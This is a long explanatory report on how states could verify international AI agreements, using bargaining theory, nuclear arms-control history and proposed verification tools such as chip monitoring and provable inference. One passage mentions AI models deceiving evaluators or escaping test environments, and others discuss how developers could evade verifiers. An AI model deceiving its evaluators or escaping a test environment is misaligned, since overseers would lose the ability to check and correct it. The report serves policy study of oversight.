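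Now suppose each state has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the other's cheating before the cheater benefits. A state that detects cheating goes back to racing, which leaves both with 0. A state that cheats while the other holds back can expect 0.6 × 40 = 24, and its victim can expect 0.6 × (−20) = −12.

| With inspection | B holds back | B races in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 30, 30 | −12, 24 |
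| A races in secret | 24, −12 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to hold back, A should now hold back too. But if A expects B to race, A should still race, because 0 is better than −12. Inspection therefore doesn't remove the need for trust, but it makes trust much easier to establish, because neither state now gains by talking the other into restraint and then cheating. Fearon thinks two states should usually be able to solve this kind of problem by communicating.

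### How likely detection has to be

Let G be what a state gains from undetected cheating, compared with keeping the deal, and L what it loses if caught. (Coe and Vaynman's G is different, because they compare success with being caught.) With a detection probability of d, cheating does not pay when

(1 − d) × G < d × L

which is the same as

d > G / (G + L)

In the example, G is 40 − 30 = 10 and L is 30 − 0 = 30, so the threshold is 10/40, or 25 per cent. If the detection probability were 20 per cent, a cheater could expect 32, more than the 30 it would get by keeping the deal.

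A threshold of 25 per cent is encouraging because a verifier can deter cheating without being able to catch most of it. However, the five sources in the earlier example fall short of that threshold, with a combined 23 per cent chance of exposing a well-hidden data centre.

False alarms raise the threshold. If an honest state has a chance f of a false accusation that ends the deal, honesty is worth less to it, and the condition becomes

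d > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the verifier in the example needs a detection probability above 32.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

### When the gain from cheating is very large

If the loss stays at 30, the threshold rises quickly with the gain.

| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 per cent |
| 30 | 50 per cent |
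| 270 | 90 per cent |
| 2,970 | 99 per cent |

A decisive lead in AI could belong near the bottom of this table, for example if it let one state disable another's nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown how to detect hidden AI projects with close to 99 per cent probability. The loss may also shrink as the gain grows, because a state with a decisive lead has less to fear from retaliation, and if the loss falls to zero, the required probability of detection rises to 100 per cent.

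Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because a cheater expects retaliation next time. The gunslingers can't rely on this threat, because whoever is shot first won't be alive to retaliate.

He also shows that no peaceful deal can hold if the advantage of attacking first is large enough compared with the losses from war. Suppose each state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war if it attacks first and 30 per cent if the other does, and each would lose the equivalent of 15 per cent of what they are disputing by fighting. Each then expects 55 per cent from attacking first and will accept no less in a peaceful deal, so no deal can satisfy both because their shares would have to total at least 110 per cent.

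*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligent AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war as one state gets close to developing it, mainly because of commitment problems. Fearon is more cautious about such extreme cases. He points out that European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but even they did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages more often reduce the number of workable deals than eliminate them all. It is also unclear whether an AI lead could be that decisive, or whether a state would be confident enough of this to risk everything on it.

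Negotiators can try to reduce the gain from cheating as well as raise the chance of detecting it. If a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, as in the Plan A scenario, the other side has many chances to find it.

Fearon describes another problem that even perfect inspection would not solve. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power in this way. An AI agreement that let one country pull far ahead could have the same effect, even if nobody cheated. Fearon notes that a rising state may be better off giving up some of its new strength to avoid an attack, so an agreement might have to limit the lead or compensate the country that falls behind.

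### Detection without a response

So far, the calculation has assumed that a state that detects cheating always responds. Fred Charles Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. If the other state responds to a detected violation with probability r, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, the condition becomes

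d × r > G / (G + L)

With the original numbers and a 50 per cent chance of a response, the detection probability has to be above 50 per cent, instead of 25 per cent, to deter cheating. If the chance of a response is below 25 per cent, even certain detection won't deter the cheater.

Ikle considered four kinds of response to a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. The loss of 30 in the example comes only from returning to the race, so sanctions or other penalties would increase it.

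Many American analysts during the Cold War doubted that the United States would have both the military means and the political will to respond to Soviet violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Some concluded that the treaties were against American interests however closely anyone monitored them. Other states also can't know how a violator weighed its chances, so it is hard to know how large a penalty would change its mind, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

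### The standard of "effective" verification

No verifier can detect every violation, so American officials developed a standard for how much verification is enough. Under this standard, a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States can be confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Early warning has the same timing condition, but the standard applies it only to militarily significant violations.

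The Congressional Research Service traces the standard to the 1970s, when officials called it "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect smaller violations that might need a political response. In practice the two were similar. Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator for Reagan, defended a missile treaty in 1988 by saying he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" in its verification measures. He thought that if the Soviet Union deployed a militarily meaningful force, there was a real prospect that the United States would notice some sign of it.

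New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls this the Baker-Nitze test, after Nitze and James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Violations can be significant "individually or cumulatively", so a verifier can't ignore a series of small ones. The acceptable margin of error depends on the situation. When the United States and the Soviet Union each had about 30,000 warheads, either could perhaps tolerate missing a good many. The margin is much smaller when the aim is to stop a country from getting its first bomb.

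This standard fits the deterrence condition fairly well. Small violations usually bring small gains, so a low chance of detection is enough to deter them. Deterring large violations requires a higher chance of detection, but they also tend to leave more evidence.

It is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how many hidden chips would be significant, and the number will fall as algorithms improve. Whether a violation matters is also partly a political judgement, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a response was needed.

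### The nuclear test ban

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but left underground tests legal. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections they would need to verify a ban on those too.

At the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1976, Sweden proposed an international group of experts on monitoring a complete nuclear test ban. The resulting Group of Scientific Experts worked on exchanging and analysing records from seismic stations, which measure vibrations in the ground. Analysts can estimate where an explosion took place by comparing when its waves arrive at different stations. American, Soviet and Chinese experts all contributed information to the group, according to a later Conference on Disarmament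 report.

In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe three worldwide trials of the system, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. They worked at the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR and took part in much of this history, so they may overstate their group's influence. But the treaty's negotiators were instructed to take the group's work into account, according to the instructions reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

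Formal negotiations lasted from 1994 to 1996, and the third trial was running at full scale from January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996), so the negotiators could draw on a system that scientists were already operating. But according to the Acronym Institute, the talks could not finish before 1996 because China wanted to continue testing and France wanted to keep the option open.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it has never entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Its monitoring network operates anyway, and Ringdal and colleagues report that it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. North Korea had not signed the treaty, so this record is good evidence that the network can detect nuclear tests but little evidence of whether detection deters members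 from cheating.

### The INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. The two countries also exchanged data and inspected sites that had housed the missiles. By 1991 they had destroyed all the banned missiles. The treaty still ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew over a new Russian missile, the 9M729.

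The treaty's inspections had ended 18 years earlier, in May 2001, as its terms provided, and a former State Department official argues in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that this left the treaty vulnerable. The inspectors might have missed the new missile anyway, because they watched one plant in each country and had no right to search undeclared sites.

The United States learned of the missile after 2010. The official raised it with Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, but they would not acknowledge that it existed. They later admitted it existed but denied that its range broke the treaty. In March 2017 General Paul Selva told Congress that Russia had begun to deploy it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Mauricio Baker tentatively concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control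 Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that American monitoring was adequate.

The main failure came after detection. Years of complaints did not outweigh whatever Russia expected to gain from the missile. Anderson and Nelson (2019) argue that the treaty no longer fitted American or Russian views of strategic stability. Under the deterrence condition, a state that values a deal less has less to lose by cheating, so a detection probability that deterred the Soviet Union in 1988 might not have deterred Russia in 2014.

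### Treaties without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a member from the beginning but ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

This fits the bargaining argument, but it doesn't prove that inspections would have stopped the programme. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains that biological weapons work can be hard to distinguish from legitimate research and that staff can clean a laboratory quickly. Inspectors might therefore have found little. Members do exchange voluntary annual reports, but 74 of the 113 countries that submitted one in the latest count kept it restricted.

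The last major attempt to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001. In September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify the convention. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that software could help compare reports and identify questions worth asking, but can't give anyone inspection rights that the members haven't agreed to.

The Arms Control Association (2010) argues that weak verification has historically encouraged violations and inhibited appropriate responses to them. A government that can't show others convincing evidence of a violation will find it harder to persuade them to impose sanctions.

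The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions. The United States and Russia agreed that neither would have more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, said detailed verification was unnecessary because both countries already planned to make the reductions. If a country has nothing to gain from cheating, the risk of detection isn't needed to deter it. But such a treaty changes very little, and Baker quotes the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis dismissing it as "domestic political theater".

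### The record of nuclear verification

Baker's 2023 report is the most detailed attempt to draw lessons for AI from nuclear agreements. He divides these agreements into three types and finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each type has had no known major failure.

| Agreements | Strongest system | Its record | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Found undeclared nuclear activities in Iran | Missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
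| US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits | Data exchanges, on-site inspections and national technical means | One serious alleged violation, of the INF Treaty, which the United States detected | Several accusations, many of them ambiguous |
| Test bans | The international network of sensors | Detected all six North Korean tests | A possible test in 1979 that remains unresolved |

No country has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Baker cites a count of seven members that pursued them. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had a bomb.

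This is a good record, but it is based on very few attempts to cheat. A system with only a 50 per cent chance of detecting each serious attempt would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Baker describes the Additional Protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. There may have been few attempts because the Protocol deters cheating, or because most of its members never wanted nuclear weapons.

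Some violations could also have remained secret. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, since countries often want others to know about their nuclear weapons and new governments sometimes reveal what earlier ones hid. Those reasons may not apply to AI, because a state with a secret AI project might gain more by continuing to hide it.

The IAEA can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Such delays may be tolerable when a weapons programme takes many years, but they would be much too long for a training run that takes a month.

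### Does political will come first?

Some people think verification matters less than this argument suggests. They argue that governments will find a way to check an agreement if they want one, and will use verification as an excuse to avoid it if they don't.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. According to *Verification*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the first important dispute with the Soviet Union was over how controls would relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons, rather than how much inspection was needed. The Soviet Union later refused inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s because it feared espionage, but accepted them in 1987.

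The INF Treaty is perhaps the strongest evidence for this view. Brookings (2016) asks why a treaty that was out of reach in 1981–83 became possible in 1985–87. The former State Department official gives much of the credit to the new American missiles in Europe, which put Moscow at risk of an attack without warning and made the Soviet Union more eager for a deal. Better inspection technology is unlikely to explain the change, because the inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles.

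In a related argument about abolishing nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) considers verification important but less vital than enforcement and the political relations between states, since even perfect verification would not settle what to do about a violator. But it also accepts arms-control expert Patricia Lewis's point that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement. The INF case supports both points.

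But political will partly depends on verification. In the first table above, both states want restraint and still race. A government that can't tell whether its rival is complying has a sensible reason to stay out of an agreement, which outsiders could easily mistake for a lack of interest. The Congressional Research Service finds that arms-control agreements became more common as satellites and other monitoring technologies improved.

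Verification probably has less influence than political will on whether serious talks begin, but more on what they can cover and how quickly they can finish. If so, it makes sense to develop verification tools before governments want them. The scientific group on nuclear test-ban monitoring started work 18 years before the final negotiations. Those talks lasted two years, which might not have been enough time to design and test a worldwide monitoring network from scratch.

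Baker recommends preparing similarly for AI by developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets and setting up a limited verification system that governments can expand when they are ready. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

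A limited system can also be hard to improve. Experts cited by Baker say the negotiators of the original IAEA safeguards expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and thought governments would refuse broader inspections. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, but it needed the Additional Protocol for wider access. Each country had to accept the protocol separately, and some never have. Baker therefore wants the first AI agreements to include flexible powers, though governments nervous about inspections may resist them.

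## What an AI agreement would have to check, and how ready the tools are

The scope of a limited first agreement on AI largely determines what a verifier must check. If two governments promise to share what they learn about AI risks, each can judge the other's contributions as they arrive. If they promise not to train models above some size, inspectors have to account for most of the world's AI chips. If they promise to keep humans in control of weapons, inspectors have to find out what a missile's software does after launch.

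### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues sorted possible agreements into five families. They judged whether states could verify an example from each family today, and whether they could after five years of serious preparation. The regulation family has two examples because the answers differ so much within it.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
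|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
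| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows come from the risk of misuse. A donor can confirm that its chips reached the right university but can't be sure what the recipient will do with them three years later. Harack and colleagues expect better tools to help only slightly, so the donor has to be willing to accept the risk.

Pooling is easier to verify because the members of a joint institution normally see what it does with their contributions. Most earlier examples involved fairly low stakes, but the European Coal and Steel Community covered industries central to its members' security and prosperity.

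Data-centre rules improve the most. One state can't reliably find out today which computations run in another's data centres. Harack and colleagues would solve this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from some data, such as a model or a program. The string doesn't reveal the data, but nobody can later substitute different data, because the strings would not match. The scheme has three steps:

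1. The data centre produces commitments for its code, models and data as it works.
2. The operator later brings the originals to a neutral data centre, where a computer checks that they match the commitments.
3. The computer tests the originals against the agreed rules and gives the verifier only the result.

The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features of existing chips, or from new devices fitted to the network. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work. That looks optimistic, since they also see many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing them at scale. New features inside the chips would take several years, and a rival could not inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

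Weapons remain difficult to check even after five years. Unlike a data centre, which stays in one place and has room for monitoring equipment, a drone moves around, may be out of contact for hours, and can receive new software minutes after an inspector leaves. Its owner also has good reason to hide how it chooses targets, because an enemy who knew could learn to evade it. Harack and colleagues attribute the low rating to a combination of technical limits and political sensitivity of this kind. They are even more pessimistic about cyberweapons, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

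All of these judgements depend on political will. The five years begin when governments start a serious effort. Without that effort, Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable.

### One rule, followed from start to finish

Baker and colleagues work through a rule that seems modest compared with a ban. Under it, nobody may widely deploy a powerful AI model until someone has evaluated its risks to international security and found them manageable. Suppose a developer says its new model passed the required tests and is now in public use. The verifier has to establish four things.

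1. The model and its answers came from the process the developer described. Otherwise the developer could test a harmless model and serve a different one.
2. The test results are real, and the model has the properties that the rule requires.
3. The known data centres have no large amount of unexplained computing. Otherwise an untested model could be running in the same building.
4. There is no hidden data centre, or large scattered collection of chips, where an untested model could run.

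The first two tasks concern declared computing and the last two undeclared computing. A cheater needs to get past only one of them, and will choose the easiest. If d₁ to d₄ are the detection probabilities for the four tasks, then

chance of detecting a careful cheater = the smallest of d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄

If the probabilities are 95, 90, 80 and 25 per cent, the cheater builds a hidden site and the verifier has a 25 per cent chance of detecting it. Improving the model tests from 90 to 99 per cent would not change this. Several sources of evidence about hidden sites can make up for each other's weaknesses, but good evidence about declared models can't make up for poor evidence about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues add that the formula doesn't cover a cheater who commits small violations under several headings at once.

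A verifier would have to do more than test the products a developer sells. Those tests would miss a model used only inside a company or an army, and the developer might recognise the verifier's questions and answer them with a safer model.

The word "widely" makes the rule easier to check, because serving millions of people takes thousands of chips. But it also excludes small deployments, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved only about 700 agents. The rule would also have to count publishing a model's weights as deployment. Publication uses almost no computing power, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

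China already has part of such a rule in its domestic law. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained in an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that some companies must complete security assessments and filings before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. But these duties apply only to companies that offer a public service in mainland China, and no outside evaluator has a right to follow a model's development. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it is only guidance. An agreement could build on these inspections, although the other side would still need a way to check the Chinese regulators' findings.

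The same four tasks would serve many other rules. Baker and colleagues list rules that would halt development of a risky model, require disclosure of the computing power used in training, or commit a country to sharing its best model with others. For each rule, most of the work is identifying the models, data and code that somebody used. The verifier can then run the test the rule calls for. Governments could therefore start building verification tools before they agree on the rules.

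### The six layers and their state of development

Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks. In principle, one complete layer could verify the rule by itself, and the others would provide redundancy. The table shows how developed each layer was in July 2025, when they wrote.

| Layer | What it contributes | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
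| Security features in AI chips | A record of each chip's activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common in current chips | Open, well-tested designs; a way to compare a finished chip with its design; replacements for insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Related networking technology | Suitable taps; software to analyse the data; small clusters that both sides trust |
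| Analog sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, combined with re-runs of declared work | Related sensor technology | Good predictions of power use; tests for faked code and data; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Precedents in other fields | A dependable way to recognise lies |
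| National intelligence | Information from human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Agencies that already do this | Evidence that other countries can check |

The three human layers could begin with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a capable opponent. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. They left satellite images and public records out of the six layers because they regard them as less robust supplements.

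Zero-knowledge proofs of AI outputs have become much faster to produce since then. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model generated a particular answer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, for a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer takes about 18 seconds, compared with the 41 days implied by the figures Karvonen and colleagues quoted for a fairly small model.

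Proving every answer would still take far too much computing power. Per chip, FlashProve is about 72 times slower than ordinary use of the model, so a service that runs on 1,000 chips would need roughly 72,000 more to prove everything. Proving a random sample would take much less. As with re-runs of declared work, proofs for 300 random answers would probably expose a provider that secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its answers. If each answer were about 1,000 tokens long, one H100 could produce those 300 proofs in about 47 minutes.

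Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would help with the first of the verifier's four tasks, since they show that the model answering is the one that was tested. They don't show whether the model is safe, how it was trained, or anything about chips elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, the developers don't guarantee that their paper, their formally verified protocol and the running code match exactly, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

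### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that AI much smarter than humans at every mental task would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. They acknowledge that experts disagree about this, but argue that even a 10 per cent risk would justify stopping. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards such systems, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

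The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. These limits are very low. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in 29 days, and ten would reach the lower limit in the same time. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have banned it.

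Much of this activity is too small for the system that Baker and colleagues describe, which covers thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the amount that Scher and colleagues would ban. The stricter treaty therefore needs tools that can detect smaller amounts of computation, as well as more inspectors. Its verifiers would locate existing chips, move them into monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory, and check whether each facility is running old models or training new ones.

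The draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This may be the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and try it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods, so most of the verification would have to come from the three human layers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published studies of verification can serve as a guide for evaders.

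A ban on superintelligence also requires more certainty than a rule about evaluations. A developer that skips an evaluation might gain a few months on its competitors, so a moderate risk of detection could deter it. Secretly building superintelligence could bring such a decisive advantage that only near-certain detection would deter an attempt. The draft therefore requires the most certainty about some of the activities that are hardest to detect.

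Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will does not exist. A Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else might do so in a couple of years if both countries paused. The treaty would therefore have to include nearly every country, and its members would have to sanction those that refuse to join and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects.

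### A gradual route

The Safe AI Forum published a more cautious proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include Chinese and American researchers. The paper starts from commitments that the two countries might share and considers how to turn them into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "We ran these tests on this model before releasing it, and it scored below this limit" can be checked, unlike "We will develop AI responsibly".

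Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Presumably, oversight would include audits and interviews, proof would include cryptographic evidence such as FlashProve's, and infrastructure would include monitoring equipment in data centres. They stress that the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing, and discussion with governments and companies. They also consider how the two countries could research verification in a way that both trust, which matters because neither is likely to accept a device that the other designed alone.

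There is some interest in this on the Chinese side. In August 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which calls for safety tests that third parties can repeat and for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong points out that modern cryptography can prove such facts without revealing a model's weights. A scholar's article does not commit the Chinese government, but this one supports much the same tools as the American proposals.

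The strict and gradual routes share more of their early steps than their later ones. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages, and early steps such as tracking chips would be useful for either route. Avellar and Grunewald expect that the methods they recommend for export controls could later help monitor international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research, and calls for early work on trusted data centres, protection of model weights against theft, and chips that can run models but not train them.

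Harack and colleagues recommend steps a government can take alone, such as keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could later visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. They also suggest that governments develop their own tests for AI models and keep some of the tests secret.

A different proposal needs very little verification. A July 2026 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment recommends that the United States and China improve AI safety in parallel and exchange selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. This belongs to the "transfer knowledge" family, which Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today. It would help if each country wants to be careful anyway and lacks only the knowledge, but not if a government wants to slow down and fears that its rival won't.

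### Whether nuclear agreements are a good model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn are among those who doubt that nuclear agreements are a good guide to AI. Plutonium is scarce and has few civilian uses, whereas banks, hospitals and universities all use AI chips. A nuclear inspector can learn a lot by weighing material, but an AI inspector who has counted every chip in a building still doesn't know whether the chips are being used to design medicines or train a forbidden model. An AI model is also just a file, so anyone who has it can copy it.

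Supporters of verification reply that they want to monitor hardware because software is so hard to follow. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, says a limit on training compute would be the most straightforward to verify. An agreement could require data-centre owners to produce logs of how they used their chips. This reply is convincing for large, known sites, but much less so for small or hidden ones.

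The same article treats the omission of underground tests from the 1963 test-ban treaty as a warning. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly limit the size of training runs but leave out military models and research. The 1963 treaty still ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. An AI agreement with large gaps might achieve less, because a state could move its most dangerous work into areas that nobody inspects.

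A more serious objection is that the compute needed to train a given model falls over time, which could undo an agreement that works at first. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. If the requirement halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls to 10²² FLOP in about four and a half years. Developers could then train the model just below the agreement's lower limit, without approval or monitoring. Scher and colleagues reply that the coalition could reduce its limits, and their proposed research ban is meant to slow the improvement of algorithms. But reducing the limits would extend the agreement to more small users, and the research ban is hard to verify.

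Harack and colleagues think data-centre rules could become verifiable if monitoring extends to small data centres, even under their pessimistic assumptions about algorithms and distributed training. They acknowledge an important exception for the most powerful consumer graphics chips, which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement might have to regulate these chips too or restrict their AI functions. That would bring inspections much closer to people's private lives and probably make an agreement less popular.

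Sceptics also point out that software can leave no trace visible to outsiders. A state that has already trained a forbidden model can delete the logs and keep the model on a few disks, and inspectors who arrive later would have little chance of finding it. The best reply is that a stored model does nothing until someone runs it, and running many copies takes many chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes to stop a model's weights from leaving a monitored data centre and then watch that data centre closely. This could work for future models if verifiers start early enough, but it can't work for models already in circulation or for a few copies running on ordinary hardware.

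### The letter from AI company staff

Some of the demand for verification now comes from the companies that build AI. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The letter asks for the means to slow down together if that becomes necessary, not for an immediate halt.

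When Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an argument for verification, because a government that could confirm a Chinese pause would have one less reason not to pause itself.

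Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues are more reserved about the letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They still recommend that the government speed up research on verification, because it would be hard to improvise if the danger proved great and would cost little if it didn't.

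Their version of pacing would be hard to check with existing methods. It would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. Beyond them, companies would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. All of this work could run on the same chips in the same building and use the same amount of power, so a verifier would have to know what the research was about. That requires the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, and two rival governments would have to grant it to each other or to someone both trust.

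### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two presidents met three times in 2026. At their summit in Beijing in May, they discussed an official dialogue on AI. China announced it as a formal result, but the United States issued no matching statement at first, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In Washington in September, they confirmed the dialogue and added the channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent said that in Shenzhen in November they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

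| Result | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Yes. Each government can see whether the other attends and what it contributes. |
| Notice of serious incidents | Only partly. Silence could mean that nothing happened or that a government hid it. |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Hardly at all with present methods. |

The military promise falls into the category that Harack and colleagues rate lowest. From outside, a weapon that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't. Even if a person presses a button, an observer can't tell whether they considered the decision or automatically accepted the computer's advice. There is also no written text to check compliance against.

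In November 2024 the United States and China reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends extending it into a dialogue on other military uses. A promise about nuclear weapons may hold without inspections, because neither president has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. A similar promise about drones is more likely to need inspections. A drone that attacks without waiting for permission may win a fight against one that waits, so a commander would have a stronger reason to break the promise.

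Mistrust has limited what the talks can cover. On 8 September, shortly before the Washington summit, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically copying the abilities of American models by training on their answers. China called the accusation groundless. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* also reports that Beijing objects to measures that could make it harder for China to catch up. A common limit on new models could do that by preserving the American lead, so even perfect verification would not make it attractive to China.

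George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, told the newspaper that the talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks they could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without waiting for trust. Her view fits the purpose of verification better, but her proposal would work only if each government could tell when the other had passed a warning sign. At present, neither can reliably do so even within its own country.

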